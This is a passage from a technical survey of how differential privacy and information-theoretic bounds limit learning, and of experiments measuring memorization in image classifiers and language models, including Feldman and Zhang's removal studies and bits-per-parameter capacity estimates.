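Privacy also limits what a model can learn from two or three examples. Each changed label multiplies the permitted ratio by e^ε, so a guarantee of ε for one label becomes *k*ε for *k* labels, a property called group privacy. δ grows to at most *k* · e^((*k*−1)ε) · δ. Feldman's paper gives *k* · e^(*k*−1) · δ, which is a valid bound only if ε is at most 1. If δ is small enough to ignore, a private model correctly labels a subpopulation with *k* training examples with probability at most e^(*k*ε)/|Y|.

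In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and ten labels, privacy at ε = 1 lowers accuracy by at least 5.9 points through errors on singletons. Subpopulations with exactly two training examples hold about 4.4% of the data, and a private model must mislabel at least 26% of them, which adds 1.1 points to the minimum loss. The bound gives no minimum loss for subpopulations with three or more examples. At ε = 0.1, it applies to subpopulations with up to 23 examples, and the minimum total loss is about 24 points, on top of a best achievable error of 15%.

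### Large privacy budgets

Once ε exceeds ln |Y| (about 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand), e^ε/|Y| is above 1 and Theorem 4.8 places no limit on accuracy. A weaker limit still applies. A model trained without a singleton's label gets it wrong with probability 1 − 1/|Y|, and training on the label can divide that probability by at most e^ε, so the error on a singleton is at least about e^(−ε)(1 − 1/|Y|). At ε = 8 that is 0.0003, so a private algorithm could get 9,997 of every 10,000 singletons right. In the Zipf example, the loss would be about 0.002 points. The theorem therefore cannot explain the accuracy that models lose at ε = 8.

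How quickly the limit weakens depends on which training sets count as neighbours. The table gives the lowest possible error on a singleton with equally likely labels and δ = 0.

| ε | 10 labels, neighbours differ by one example | 10 labels, neighbours differ in one label | 1,000 labels, neighbours differ by one example | 1,000 labels, neighbours differ in one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 77% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
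| ln 6 ≈ 1.8 | 40% | 60% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 14% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 25% |

At ε = 8 and 1,000 labels, the minimum error is 25% under one definition of neighbouring datasets and 0.03% under a weaker one, in which neighbours differ by the presence of one example. Under the weaker definition, changing a label takes two steps, removing the example and adding it back with a new label, so the guarantee for the change is only 2ε. Ghazi and colleagues point out that the DP-SGD results they compare with their own use the weaker definition.

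However, DP-SGD guarantees more than its (ε, δ) pair states. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, bounded the success of an attacker who knows every training record but one and tries to reconstruct the last. Reading a singleton's label off the model's prediction is an attack of this kind, so their bound also limits accuracy on singletons. If every example takes part in every training step, the chance of a correct label is at most

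exp(−(√(ln |Y|) − √(*T*/2σ²))²),

where *T* is the number of steps and σ is the noise multiplier, the size of the noise relative to the largest contribution that one example can make. (The limit is 1 if the second root is larger than the first.) A run with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ has *T*/σ² of about 2.77. The formula then gives at most 89% accuracy on singletons with ten equally likely labels, and at most 12% with a thousand.

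DP-SGD at ε = 8 may therefore lose a good deal of accuracy on the long tail even though the (ε, δ) guarantee does not require it. The size of the loss depends on how the model is trained. Most runs use random batches instead of the whole training set at each step, and Hayes and colleagues found that settings with the same (ε, δ) can differ considerably in how well they prevent reconstruction. The labels of real singletons are also usually at least partly predictable from the other data.

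### Convex learning

Private learning can also lose accuracy on data without a long tail. The best understood case is convex learning, in which the loss is a bowl-shaped function of *d* parameters, so every local minimum is global. Linear regression and support vector machines are examples.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, analysed the average loss on the training set. They proved that the best (ε, δ)-private algorithm exceeds the minimum by an amount of order √*d*/(ε*n*), up to logarithmic factors. With δ = 0 the cost is of order *d*/(ε*n*), which is much worse when there are many parameters. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, extended the analysis to new data. They showed that a noisy form of gradient descent has an excess loss of order

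1/√*n* + √(*d* · log(1/δ))/(ε*n*),

and that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The first term comes from having a finite sample and is present even without privacy. The second is the error that privacy adds, and it shrinks faster as the training set grows. One example's share of an average is 1/*n*, so the noise that hides it can shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. The factor √*d* arises because the algorithm adds noise to each of the *d* parameters, and the length of the whole noise vector grows in proportion to √*d*.

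If *d* = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², then ignoring constant factors, a million examples make the first term 0.001 and the second, the privacy term, about 0.00017. Privacy therefore adds about a sixth to the excess loss. The two terms are equal at about 28,000 examples, and with 1,000 examples the privacy term is five times the first. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) achieves the optimal rates with algorithms that run in time proportional to the number of examples, and describes privacy as free under mild assumptions. The exception is when there are at least as many parameters as examples, in which case privacy provably raises the excess loss. Neural networks often have more parameters than examples, but their loss is not convex, so the formula does not predict their accuracy.

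The hard problems used to prove the lower bound amount to estimating the averages of *d* attributes at once. They have no rare subpopulations, and privacy reduces accuracy on them because there are so many attributes.

Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied learners that do better than any private algorithm can. They measured memorization by the number of training examples that a membership test can pick out from the finished model while rarely flagging new examples. On the hardest convex problems, including some that use ordinary Euclidean distance, if a learner's excess loss α is lower than the best private excess loss by a factor of order log² *n*, a test can identify on the order of 1/α² training examples. About that many examples are enough to reach an excess loss of α, so a learner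 that uses its data efficiently reveals a constant fraction of its training set. Doing better than private learning on these problems requires memorization in this sense, but the memorized examples need not be atypical.

### Thresholds

On some tasks, privacy makes learning impossible. A threshold rule labels numbers as above or below an unknown cutoff, such as the weight that separates two species of bird. Without privacy, the rule is easy to learn. The learner can use the smallest training example labelled "above" as its cutoff, and its error is the share of new examples that fall between the true cutoff and the learned one. With 43 examples, the error is at most 1/16 with probability at least 15/16, however finely the scale measures weight. But the learned cutoff is one of the training records, so the model reveals that record.

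*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) proved that a private learner for this task needs at least on the order of log\* *k* examples when there are *k* possible values. Log\* *k* is the number of times one must take the logarithm of *k* to get down to 1 or less. It grows very slowly. When *k* is 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, log\* *k* is only 5 in base 2. But it has no upper limit, so no finite number of examples is enough when there are infinitely many possible values.

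The proof begins with a theorem from combinatorics, which shows that for any learner there is a large set of values on which the probability of predicting "above" for a point depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below it. If the learner is accurate, this probability must rise from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3 across the *m* training examples, so at one of them it jumps by an amount of order 1/*m*. Moving that example within the gap between its neighbours moves the jump too, so the jump reveals the example's position. A private learner can keep that position private only if there are at most roughly 2^(*m*²) possibilities. If the gap contains more possible values than that, the learner needs more examples.

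For 64-bit numbers, the loss of accuracy is modest. A standard private method, the exponential mechanism, picks a rule at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the number of training examples the rule gets right. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) gives a formula that bounds this method's errors. By that formula, with probability at least 15/16, a learner choosing among the thresholds on 2^64 values with ε = 1 will misclassify at most about 94 training examples, which is under 1% of a training set of 10,000.

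### How much more data a private learner needs

The result about thresholds extends to other yes-or-no classification tasks through a quantity called the Littlestone dimension. It is defined by a game in which an adversary presents examples one at a time, and the learner guesses each label before seeing the correct answer. The adversary can choose the answers as it goes, as long as some rule in the class fits them all. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. For thresholds on an infinite domain, it is infinite, because the adversary can keep presenting a value between the highest one labeled "below" and the lowest one labeled "above", and call every guess wrong.

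Alon and colleagues showed that a class of rules with infinite Littlestone dimension has no private learner. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the converse, that a private learner exists whenever the dimension is finite. Their learner was far from practical because it needed a number of examples doubly exponential in the dimension *L*. Lyu (2025), in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*, reduced this to about *L*⁵, and in October 2026 Moran and Yan reduced it to *L* log *L*. For some tasks, privacy increases the number of examples needed by only a constant factor. For example, learning to decide whether a point lies in an unknown linear subspace of dimension at most *d* takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, with or without privacy.

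Other tasks have a much larger gap. Without privacy, the number of examples depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. In *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (November 2026), Stemmer and Tsfadia constructed classes with VC dimension 2, which a learner without privacy can learn from a fixed number of examples, and showed that a private learner with ε = 1 needs on the order of *L* log *L* examples. This disproved several researchers' conjecture that privacy adds only a dependence on log* *L*, as with thresholds. It also means that Moran and Yan's general bound is the best possible in terms of *L* alone, up to a constant factor.

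Their proof relies on group privacy. The training examples come from a hidden chain of *L* − 2 nested sets. Even if a learner knew all the other sets in the chain, (*L* − 1)⁴ candidates would remain for the missing one, and only examples drawn from that set can narrow them down. With *k* such examples, group privacy limits the increase in the chance of a correct guess to a factor of about e^*k*. The learner therefore needs on the order of log *L* examples from each of the *L* − 2 sets before it can make real use of them. As with singletons, a private algorithm cannot rely on information that only a few examples carry, even though all the sets here are equally common in the data.

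A task can be hard to learn privately and still require little memorization. Voitovych and colleagues show that any class with VC dimension *v* has an accurate learner from which no membership test can identify more than about *v* · log² *n* of the *n* training examples. For thresholds, the number does not grow with *n*. A simple learner that sets its cutoff at the smallest example labeled "above" reveals only one record, yet no private learner can match its accuracy on an infinite domain.

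## When a learner must retain information about whole examples

The label on the nightjar photograph, if chosen from ten, carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while the photograph, with its leaves, shadows and sensor noise, may carry millions. Feldman's theorem concerns only the label. But to recognize other nightjars, a model must also retain some information about how the first one looked, and a single photograph may not show which details are typical of nightjars and which are accidental. On some tasks of this kind, every accurate learner must retain a large share of the content of its training examples, even though most of it is useless.

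### Excess memorization

A sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has 1,000 bits of uncertainty, or entropy, because identifying it takes one yes-or-no answer per flip. The mutual information between a dataset and a model is how much seeing the model reduces uncertainty about the data. A model that lists the first 200 flips provides 200 bits, while one that gives only the number of heads provides about 6.

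Some of this information is the purpose of learning. If the coin may be biased, the number of heads is evidence about the bias as well as about these particular flips. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, separate the two by imagining an observer who already knows the distribution *P* that the data came from. For a training set *X* and a model *M*,

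excess memorization = I(*X*; *M* | *P*) = H(*X* | *P*) − H(*X* | *M*, *P*).

H(*X* | *P*) is the observer's uncertainty about the training set before seeing the model, and H(*X* | *M*, *P*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference equals the model's total information about the training set minus its information about the distribution.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training photograph in full, so its excess memorization is as large as it can be, even if most of its label scores are close to zero. Excess memorization doesn't measure how easily an attacker could recover the data, since a model may hold information that no practical method can extract.

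### A task that requires irrelevant details

In the main task that Brown and colleagues study, each example is a string of *d* bits from one of *N* clusters, and the learner must name the cluster of a new string. Each cluster fixes the values of the bits at a small, random set of positions. Every other bit is set by a fresh coin flip in each example. The learner knows this procedure but not which positions each cluster fixes. If there are as many equally common clusters as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons, meaning they are the only ones from their clusters.

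Suppose *d* is 10,000 and each cluster fixes 500 positions. Two strings from the same cluster agree on those 500 and, by chance, on about half of the other 9,500, or about 5,250 positions in total. Unrelated strings agree on about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. A learner that stores the whole singleton can easily recognize a new member of its cluster, because the difference of about 250 positions is five standard deviations.

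If the learner keeps only 1,600 positions of the singleton, it can't select the fixed ones, because in a single string they look like all the others. A new member of the cluster will agree with the stored part on about 840 positions, against 800 ± 20 for an unrelated string. This is enough to distinguish one cluster from random strings most of the time. But if the model has to choose among 1,000 clusters, about 23 unrelated ones will match at least as well. Because the evidence is spread over the whole string, the model has to store a large part of the string, even though about 95% of what it stores is random.

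Brown and colleagues prove this for all learners. On their tasks, any algorithm whose error is within a small constant of the best achievable has excess memorization of order *nd*, a fixed fraction of all the bits in the training set. The proof turns the task into a game in which Alice holds one example from each of *k* clusters and sends a message to Bob, who must name the cluster of a new string. A message of about *d*/log *k* bits per cluster would let Bob reliably check whether his string belongs to a given cluster. But to pick the right cluster out of *k*, he needs a false-alarm rate of about 1/*k* for each, which takes on the order of *d* bits per cluster.

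The learner must retain information about whole examples because it has only one example per cluster. With ten, a free position would have the same value in all of them with probability 1 in 512, so only about 19 of the 9,500 free positions would look fixed. The learner could store, for example, 30 of the positions on which all ten examples agree. An unrelated string would match 30 fixed positions about once in a billion times, and recording them takes about 430 bits instead of 10,000. If the learner knew the distribution, it could write down a good model without looking at the data, and its excess memorization would be zero.

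A second task is meant as a simple version of language modelling. Each cluster has a random reference string, an example is an initial piece of that string with random length, and the learner must predict the next bit. Any bit of the singleton may be the answer to a later question, so there is little to leave out. When the strings contain no errors, a model whose error is ε above the best achievable needs at least

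(*d* + 1)/2 · (1 − *h*(2ε))

bits of information about a singleton, where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability *p*. For *d* = 10,000, a singleton averages about 5,000 bits, and a model within one percentage point of the best error must hold about 4,300 of them. This total includes information about the reference string, which is part of the distribution. If the examples also contain random errors, a model that approaches the best accuracy must retain nearly everything about the errors in its singletons too.

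These results limit private learning more severely than the argument about labels does. Under DP with δ = 0, replacing all *n* training examples changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most about e^(ε*n*) (when neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement). A private model therefore holds at most 1.44ε bits per example on average, or about 11.5 bits at ε = 8, while the prediction task requires thousands of bits per singleton. Feldman's bound for ten labels permits almost perfect accuracy on singletons at ε = 8 because it treats only the label as unknown. In the prediction task, the model must also store the evidence that later predictions depend on.

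It is uncertain how far this result applies to real text and photographs. The proofs assume that clusters are unrelated, so no cluster helps show which details matter in another. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which. A network trained on many kinds of bird can partly distinguish a bird from its background, so it should need to retain less from a photograph of the nightjar.

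Brown and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the stored details. They trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on synthetic data from the cluster task, then searched for inputs that a classifier rated as very likely to belong to a chosen cluster. The attacks used only the classifiers' outputs and recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

### How more examples reduce the need to memorize

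Singletons are the extreme case, and a small increase in data can remove them. With *N* equally common clusters, about *N* log *N* examples leave hardly any singletons, so the lower bound of Brown and colleagues becomes nearly trivial. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the theory to clusters with several examples. It reduces the task to one cluster, from which the learner receives *n* examples and must decide whether a new point comes from that cluster or from a background distribution.

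Their argument follows information along a chain:

new example → training data → model.

The model has no access to the new example. It has information about it only because the training data come from the same cluster. The ordinary data processing inequality states that the model cannot have more information about the new example than about the training data. A strong data processing inequality adds a factor ρ below 1:

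I(model; new example) ≤ ρ · I(model; training data).

ρ is smaller when the new example is less correlated with the training data. To classify new points with an error of at most 1/3, a model needs about a third of a bit of information about a new example from the cluster. Dividing that by ρ gives the minimum information the model must have about the training data. Some of this information is legitimate information about the cluster. Feldman and colleagues bound that part with another inequality of the same type, with factor τ, for the chain from cluster to training data to model. Excess memorization is therefore at least of order (1 − τ)/ρ.

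Feldman and colleagues consider clusters that follow a bell curve in *d* dimensions, with a randomly placed centre. They put the centre just far enough from the background for a learner to succeed with one example. For *d* = 10,000, ignoring constants, each coordinate of one example then has a correlation of 0.01 with the same coordinate of another example from the same cluster. The factor ρ is the square of this correlation, 0.0001. For each bit of information about a new example, a model must therefore retain at least 10,000 bits about the training example. A model with an error of 1/3 must retain more than 3,000 bits.

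A learner with *n* examples can average them, which partly cancels the random variation in each. The average is more strongly correlated with a new example, and the required memorization falls to order *d*/*n*. A simple algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound. It averages the examples, keeps roughly the first *d*/*n* coordinates of the average, and measures how well a new point correlates with them. It needs fewer coordinates because averaging makes each one more reliable.

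For the strings with fixed positions, which Feldman and colleagues call the sparse Boolean problem, the information a model must retain falls much faster, to order *d*/2^(2*n*). Each additional example halves the number of free positions that still look fixed, so a larger share of the remaining positions is informative. The number of positions that a model must store falls with the square of that share. If a cluster fixes 500 of 10,000 positions, the share is 5% with one example, 9.5% with two and about 46% with five. The table gives both formulas for *d* = 10,000, without constants or logarithmic factors.

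| Examples from the cluster | Bell-curve cluster, *d*/*n* | Sparse Boolean cluster, *d*/2^(2*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 2,500 bits |
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | practically 0 |

Not every entry is proven. For bell-curve clusters, the lower bound holds at any *n*, but Feldman and colleagues show that an algorithm can match it only while *n* is below a small constant times √*d*, which is 100 here. Nobody knows how quickly the required memorization falls beyond that. The sparse Boolean result holds only for *n* up to a small constant times log *d*, so the figures for 10 and 100 examples are extrapolated from the formula. The learner that stores 30 apparently fixed positions after ten examples would include one free position on average. Its excess memorization would be several bits rather than a hundredth of a bit, though still tiny compared with 10,000.

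In a mixture of many clusters, the amounts of information a learner must retain about each cluster add up. With 1,000 equally common bell-curve clusters in 10,000 dimensions and one example from each, a learner must retain on the order of 10 million bits. With about 7,000 examples in total, only about 7 clusters have a single example, but the learner must still retain about 1.4 million bits because the typical cluster has just seven examples. In long-tailed data, collecting more examples helps unevenly, since it also brings in new clusters, each with a single example.

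### How many examples a convex learner exposes

The number of bits a model memorizes doesn't show how many people's records it exposes. A model with 10,000 bits of excess memorization might contain one record in full or a single bit about each of 10,000 records. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) use a measure that counts examples instead, called conditional mutual information. It is defined for *n* pairs of examples, with a coin flip for each pair deciding which of the two goes into the training set. It measures how much the model reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. No example can contribute more than one bit, however much of its content the model holds.

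In convex learning, the loss is bowl-shaped. If the parameters are bounded and the loss changes at a limited rate, about 1/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest loss. (Here ε is an excess loss, not a privacy budget.) Attias and colleagues construct a problem on which every learner that achieves this has conditional mutual information of order 1/ε² for some distribution of the data. At an excess loss of 0.01, that means on the order of 10,000 examples and on the order of 10,000 bits of information about which examples they were. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning curved everywhere, both numbers fall to order 1/ε, or on the order of 100 at the same excess loss.

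The hard problem is essentially to find the direction of the average example in a space with very many dimensions. Suppose the training set has 100 vectors of length 1 with almost random directions in a million dimensions, and the model is their average. The model's inner product with a training example is about 0.01 larger than with a new example, because each training example makes up a hundredth of the average. These inner products vary randomly by only about 0.0001, so an attacker can identify every training example. Attias and colleagues prove that other learning methods can't avoid this. Given any accurate model for the hard problem, their attacker identifies a constant fraction of the smallest training set that suffices to learn it, while rarely mistaking a new example for a training example.

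Voitovych and colleagues show that exposure begins abruptly once a learner's loss falls below the best that private algorithms can achieve. Above that level, a learner need not expose any training examples, because private algorithms reach the same loss and no test can reliably identify even one of their examples. Once the loss is a logarithmic factor below that level, the paper's lower bound on what efficient learners expose applies. The range in between remains undecided. With ordinary Euclidean distance, accuracy can require exposure only if the model has more parameters than training examples. For some other measures of distance, the best private loss is unknown, but Voitovych and colleagues still find a loss below which efficient learners must expose a constant fraction of their training examples.

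A model can reveal which examples it was trained on even when its excess memorization is low. Voitovych and colleagues note that in these convex problems a learner can round its parameters without losing much accuracy, and so store much less information than the training set contains. An attacker can then learn whose records were in the training set but little about what those records contained. On the tasks of Brown and colleagues, however, an accurate model must store the contents.

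### Projection as a way around exposure

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, dispute the conclusion that good generalization requires memorization. They start from any trained model for the hard problem of Attias and colleagues and compress it in three steps:

1. Project the parameter vector onto a small number of random directions, of order log *n*.
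2. Blur the resulting coordinates with noise, a form of lossy compression.
3. Project the result back into the original space.

The compressed model depends on so few imprecise numbers that it can't contain much information about *n* separate coin flips. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that no attacker can then identify a constant fraction of the training examples without also wrongly marking many new ones. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) sharpen this result in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*. For large *n*, an attacker that marks at least half of the training examples 90% of the time must also mark more than 49% of an equal number of new examples, with a probability of nearly 90% or higher.

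Compression changes the generalization gap very little on average over the random directions. Sefidgaran and colleagues also give a version of this result for the loss on new data, which matters more for accuracy because a model with a small gap can still be poor.

Their result doesn't contradict the theorem of Attias and colleagues, because the compressed model breaks the theorem's condition that the parameter vector have length at most 1. Projecting back from a few random directions preserves the vector on average but makes it far longer. With *n* = 100 and the number of dimensions that the theorem assumes, the projected vector's average squared length would be about 400,000, ignoring constants. The extra length is mostly random and hides the traces of individual examples. In an ordinary application, the limit on length may be only a convenience, and a learner that can exceed it can then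 avoid retaining so much information about its examples. But this approach doesn't work on every convex problem, since Attias and colleagues also prove their lower bound on information for learners that may choose parameters outside the permitted set.

Projection does not avoid memorization on the cluster tasks either, because the bounds of Brown and colleagues and of Feldman and colleagues apply to any description of a model, with parameters of any size. A compressed model that holds too few bits about its training data must make more errors on these tasks.

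### The measured capacity of language models

A theorem can show how much an accurate model must retain on an artificial task, but experiments are needed to find how much a real network can retain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) adapt the definition of Brown and colleagues to a single trained model and a single text. Their quantity, "unintended memorization", has the same purpose as excess memorization.

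Morris and colleagues measure memorization through compression. A model that assigns probability *p* to a text can encode it in about −log₂ *p* bits. They compare the text's code length under a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language, with its code length under whichever of the reference and the trained model predicts the text better. The difference is the number of bits the trained model has memorized. For example, a random sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to encode. If a trained model can encode it in 100, the model has memorized 604 bits.

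"How much do language models memorize?" estimates the most that small GPT-style models can memorize by training them on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction is memorization. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in proportion to the size of the model. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

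Other measurements give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows a similar procedure with random labels and another family of Transformers, the network type behind most language models, and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a fixed model, and reports 2.00 bits per parameter for one model. That figure is a lower bound. Several runs with the largest datasets gave a reading of zero because training ended before the adapter had memorized any sequence by the paper's measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Capacity in this sense depends on the training procedure and the type of data as well as on the network.

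Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized it until they reached their capacity. When the dataset grew further, memorization fell and the models relied more on patterns shared between texts. This resembles the theoretical trade-off, in which more examples reduce the need to retain each one, but the experiment doesn't show how much memorization accuracy required. The measured amount of memorization also depends on the reference model, which is larger and trained on much more text, because whatever that model predicts well doesn't count as memorization.

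If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of data. Its capacity is about 0.05% of that, so it can't have memorized most of its training text. They predict that membership inference will fail on the average text for most modern language models. A model could still memorize individual passages, since 3.6 gigabytes can hold millions of them word for word.

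## Experiments that remove memorized examples from the training set

Feldman and Zhang tested whether a network's accuracy depends on memorization, which measuring memorization alone cannot show. They found the memorized training examples in three image collections, removed them and trained again. Feldman's theorem concerns an average over random problems, so no single collection can confirm or refute it. But if the theory describes real images, removing memorized examples should lower test accuracy, and many test images should each depend on one particular training example.

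### Estimating every score from the same models

Measuring label memorization directly requires removing each example in turn and retraining the model many times without it. For 50,000 photographs, this takes about 5 million training runs to reach a standard error of 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the collection. Any given photograph is then in the training set of about 70% of the models and missing from the other 30%. The estimated score of example *i* is

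(share of models trained with *i* that predict its label) − (share of models trained without *i* that predict its label).

A few thousand models are enough because the same models can be used to score every example. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 would train on the nightjar photograph and 1,200 would not. If 2,660 of the first group and 120 of the second label it "bird", its score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The nightjar photograph's influence on any test photograph is the difference between the same two groups' accuracies on that test photograph.

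The 70% subset size is a compromise, because larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out score but leave fewer models trained without any given example. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 on ImageNet. By their error bound, the typical error of an estimate is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.05 with 2,000.

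On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples (36%) had memorization scores above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

### The accuracy lost by removal

When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet examples with memorization scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples at random lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. They suggest that most randomly chosen examples are easy and add nothing beyond what the remaining examples provide.

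The difference of 0.8 points probably understates how much more a memorized example contributes to accuracy than an easy one. Removing a random 32% of the training set also removes about a third of the memorized examples, which causes part of the 2.6-point drop. The memorized set also contains wrongly labelled photographs, and removing these should raise accuracy, so the 3.4-point drop is what remains after that gain.

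The theory also predicts that if a memorized example is the only one from its subpopulation, it should greatly improve predictions on the few test images from that subpopulation and do little for the rest. Feldman and Zhang therefore searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

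| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

At this threshold, nearly nine in ten of the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test images in these pairs depend on a single training image. The CIFAR-100 pairs include at most 1,015 training images, or 2% of the training set. Removing them and retraining lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% over 100 runs. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy almost only on the test images they were paired with. In most pairs, the two images look alike.

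### What the pairs leave out

The number of pairs measures only part of the benefit. It leaves out every influence below 0.15, so it may miss a test photograph that depends a little on each of four training photographs. It also depends on which photographs are in the test set. The CIFAR-100 test set is a fifth of the size of the training set, so a subpopulation with frequency 1/*n* has on average only 0.2 photographs in the test set. On ImageNet the average is about 0.04. Most useful memorized examples would therefore have no partner in the test set even if Feldman's theory were exactly right, and pairs from a different test set would have included different training examples.

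Two other effects inflate the count. Random error in the estimates pushes some pairs past the threshold, and other pairs are artefacts of how people collected the images. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in one session. These were fewer than a fifth of the pairs, but each has a large effect, and CIFAR-100 has many of them. A network gains from memorizing such a photograph because the test set contains a copy, which would seldom happen with newly collected data.

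Becker and colleagues found that their penalty on memorization lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. To check how much duplicates contributed to this loss, they repeated the experiment on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicated test images with new photographs. The penalty lowered accuracy less there, and they conclude that duplicates cause at least part of the loss on CIFAR-100.

Feldman and Zhang consider their results strong support for the long-tail theory. *Datamodels* (2022), which studies how predictions depend on training data, more cautiously calls them "some empirical support". The pairs show that single memorized photographs decide some test predictions, but not that every accurate learner must memorize those photographs, since all the models in the experiment were trained in the standard way.

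### Removing an example versus being unable to memorize it

If a network has memorized the label of a nightjar photograph, removing the photograph from the training set also takes away everything else the network could learn from it, including what leaves and shadows look like. A network that trains on the photograph but cannot memorize its label may still learn some of this. In that respect, removal overstates how much accuracy is lost by limiting memorization.

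In another respect, the experiment understates the accuracy lost by limiting memorization, because a network trained on the reduced collection can still memorize the examples that remain. When Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the outliers most vulnerable to a privacy attack and trained again, examples that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack. This could happen, for example, if a collection has two similar nightjars and removing one leaves the other a singleton. The 3.4 points lost on ImageNet are therefore the difference between two networks that both memorize, one of which was trained on less data.

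Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that computed the estimates 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each 70% subset. Only 38 examples then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed features already reflected every training example, so leaving an example out when retraining the last layer hardly reduced its influence. They conclude that most memorization happens in the layers before the last.

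The penalty that Becker and colleagues used is closer to a real limit on memorization than removing examples is, because the network still trains on every example. On full ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy, whereas removing memorized examples lowered it. They also gave 10% of the ImageNet training examples random labels. The penalty reduced the network's accuracy on these wrong labels, while its accuracy on the correct labels stayed high. The penalty can be selective in this way when many other examples of a class contradict a wrong label, as with the pigeon labelled "frog". The test does not show that a network could distinguish a mislabelled singleton from a correctly labelled one.

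### How stable the scores are, and what they measure

Feldman and Zhang ran their search on CIFAR-100 twice, each time with 2,000 new models. The two searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each also appeared in the other. The memorization scores agreed more closely than the pairs. Three other network designs (ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet) produced similar sets of memorized examples and pairs. The scores differed more between networks that differed more in accuracy, which is expected because each score is itself a difference in accuracy.

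Studies of text also report stable rankings of examples by memorization score. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained 400 models and compared the scores from all of them with scores from subsets. With 192 models, the rank correlation was at least 0.992 on every dataset, though some agreement is guaranteed because those 192 models were among the 400. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) estimated each example's influence on itself from a single trained model. On a sentiment dataset, rankings from three training runs had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99.

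Scores from a few models can be much less reliable. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) used a different score and trained one model for each of 100 test examples, repeating this with different random seeds for a total of five runs. For the same example, the score was positive in some runs and negative in others. Such a score describes a single run and cannot establish whether a training method memorizes a particular photograph.

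Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, so researchers also use substitutes that need less. Li and colleagues describe one that records, throughout a single training run, whether the network classifies an example correctly. It has a correlation of 0.85 with the second term in Feldman and Zhang's estimator, which is the share of models trained without an example that still predict its label.

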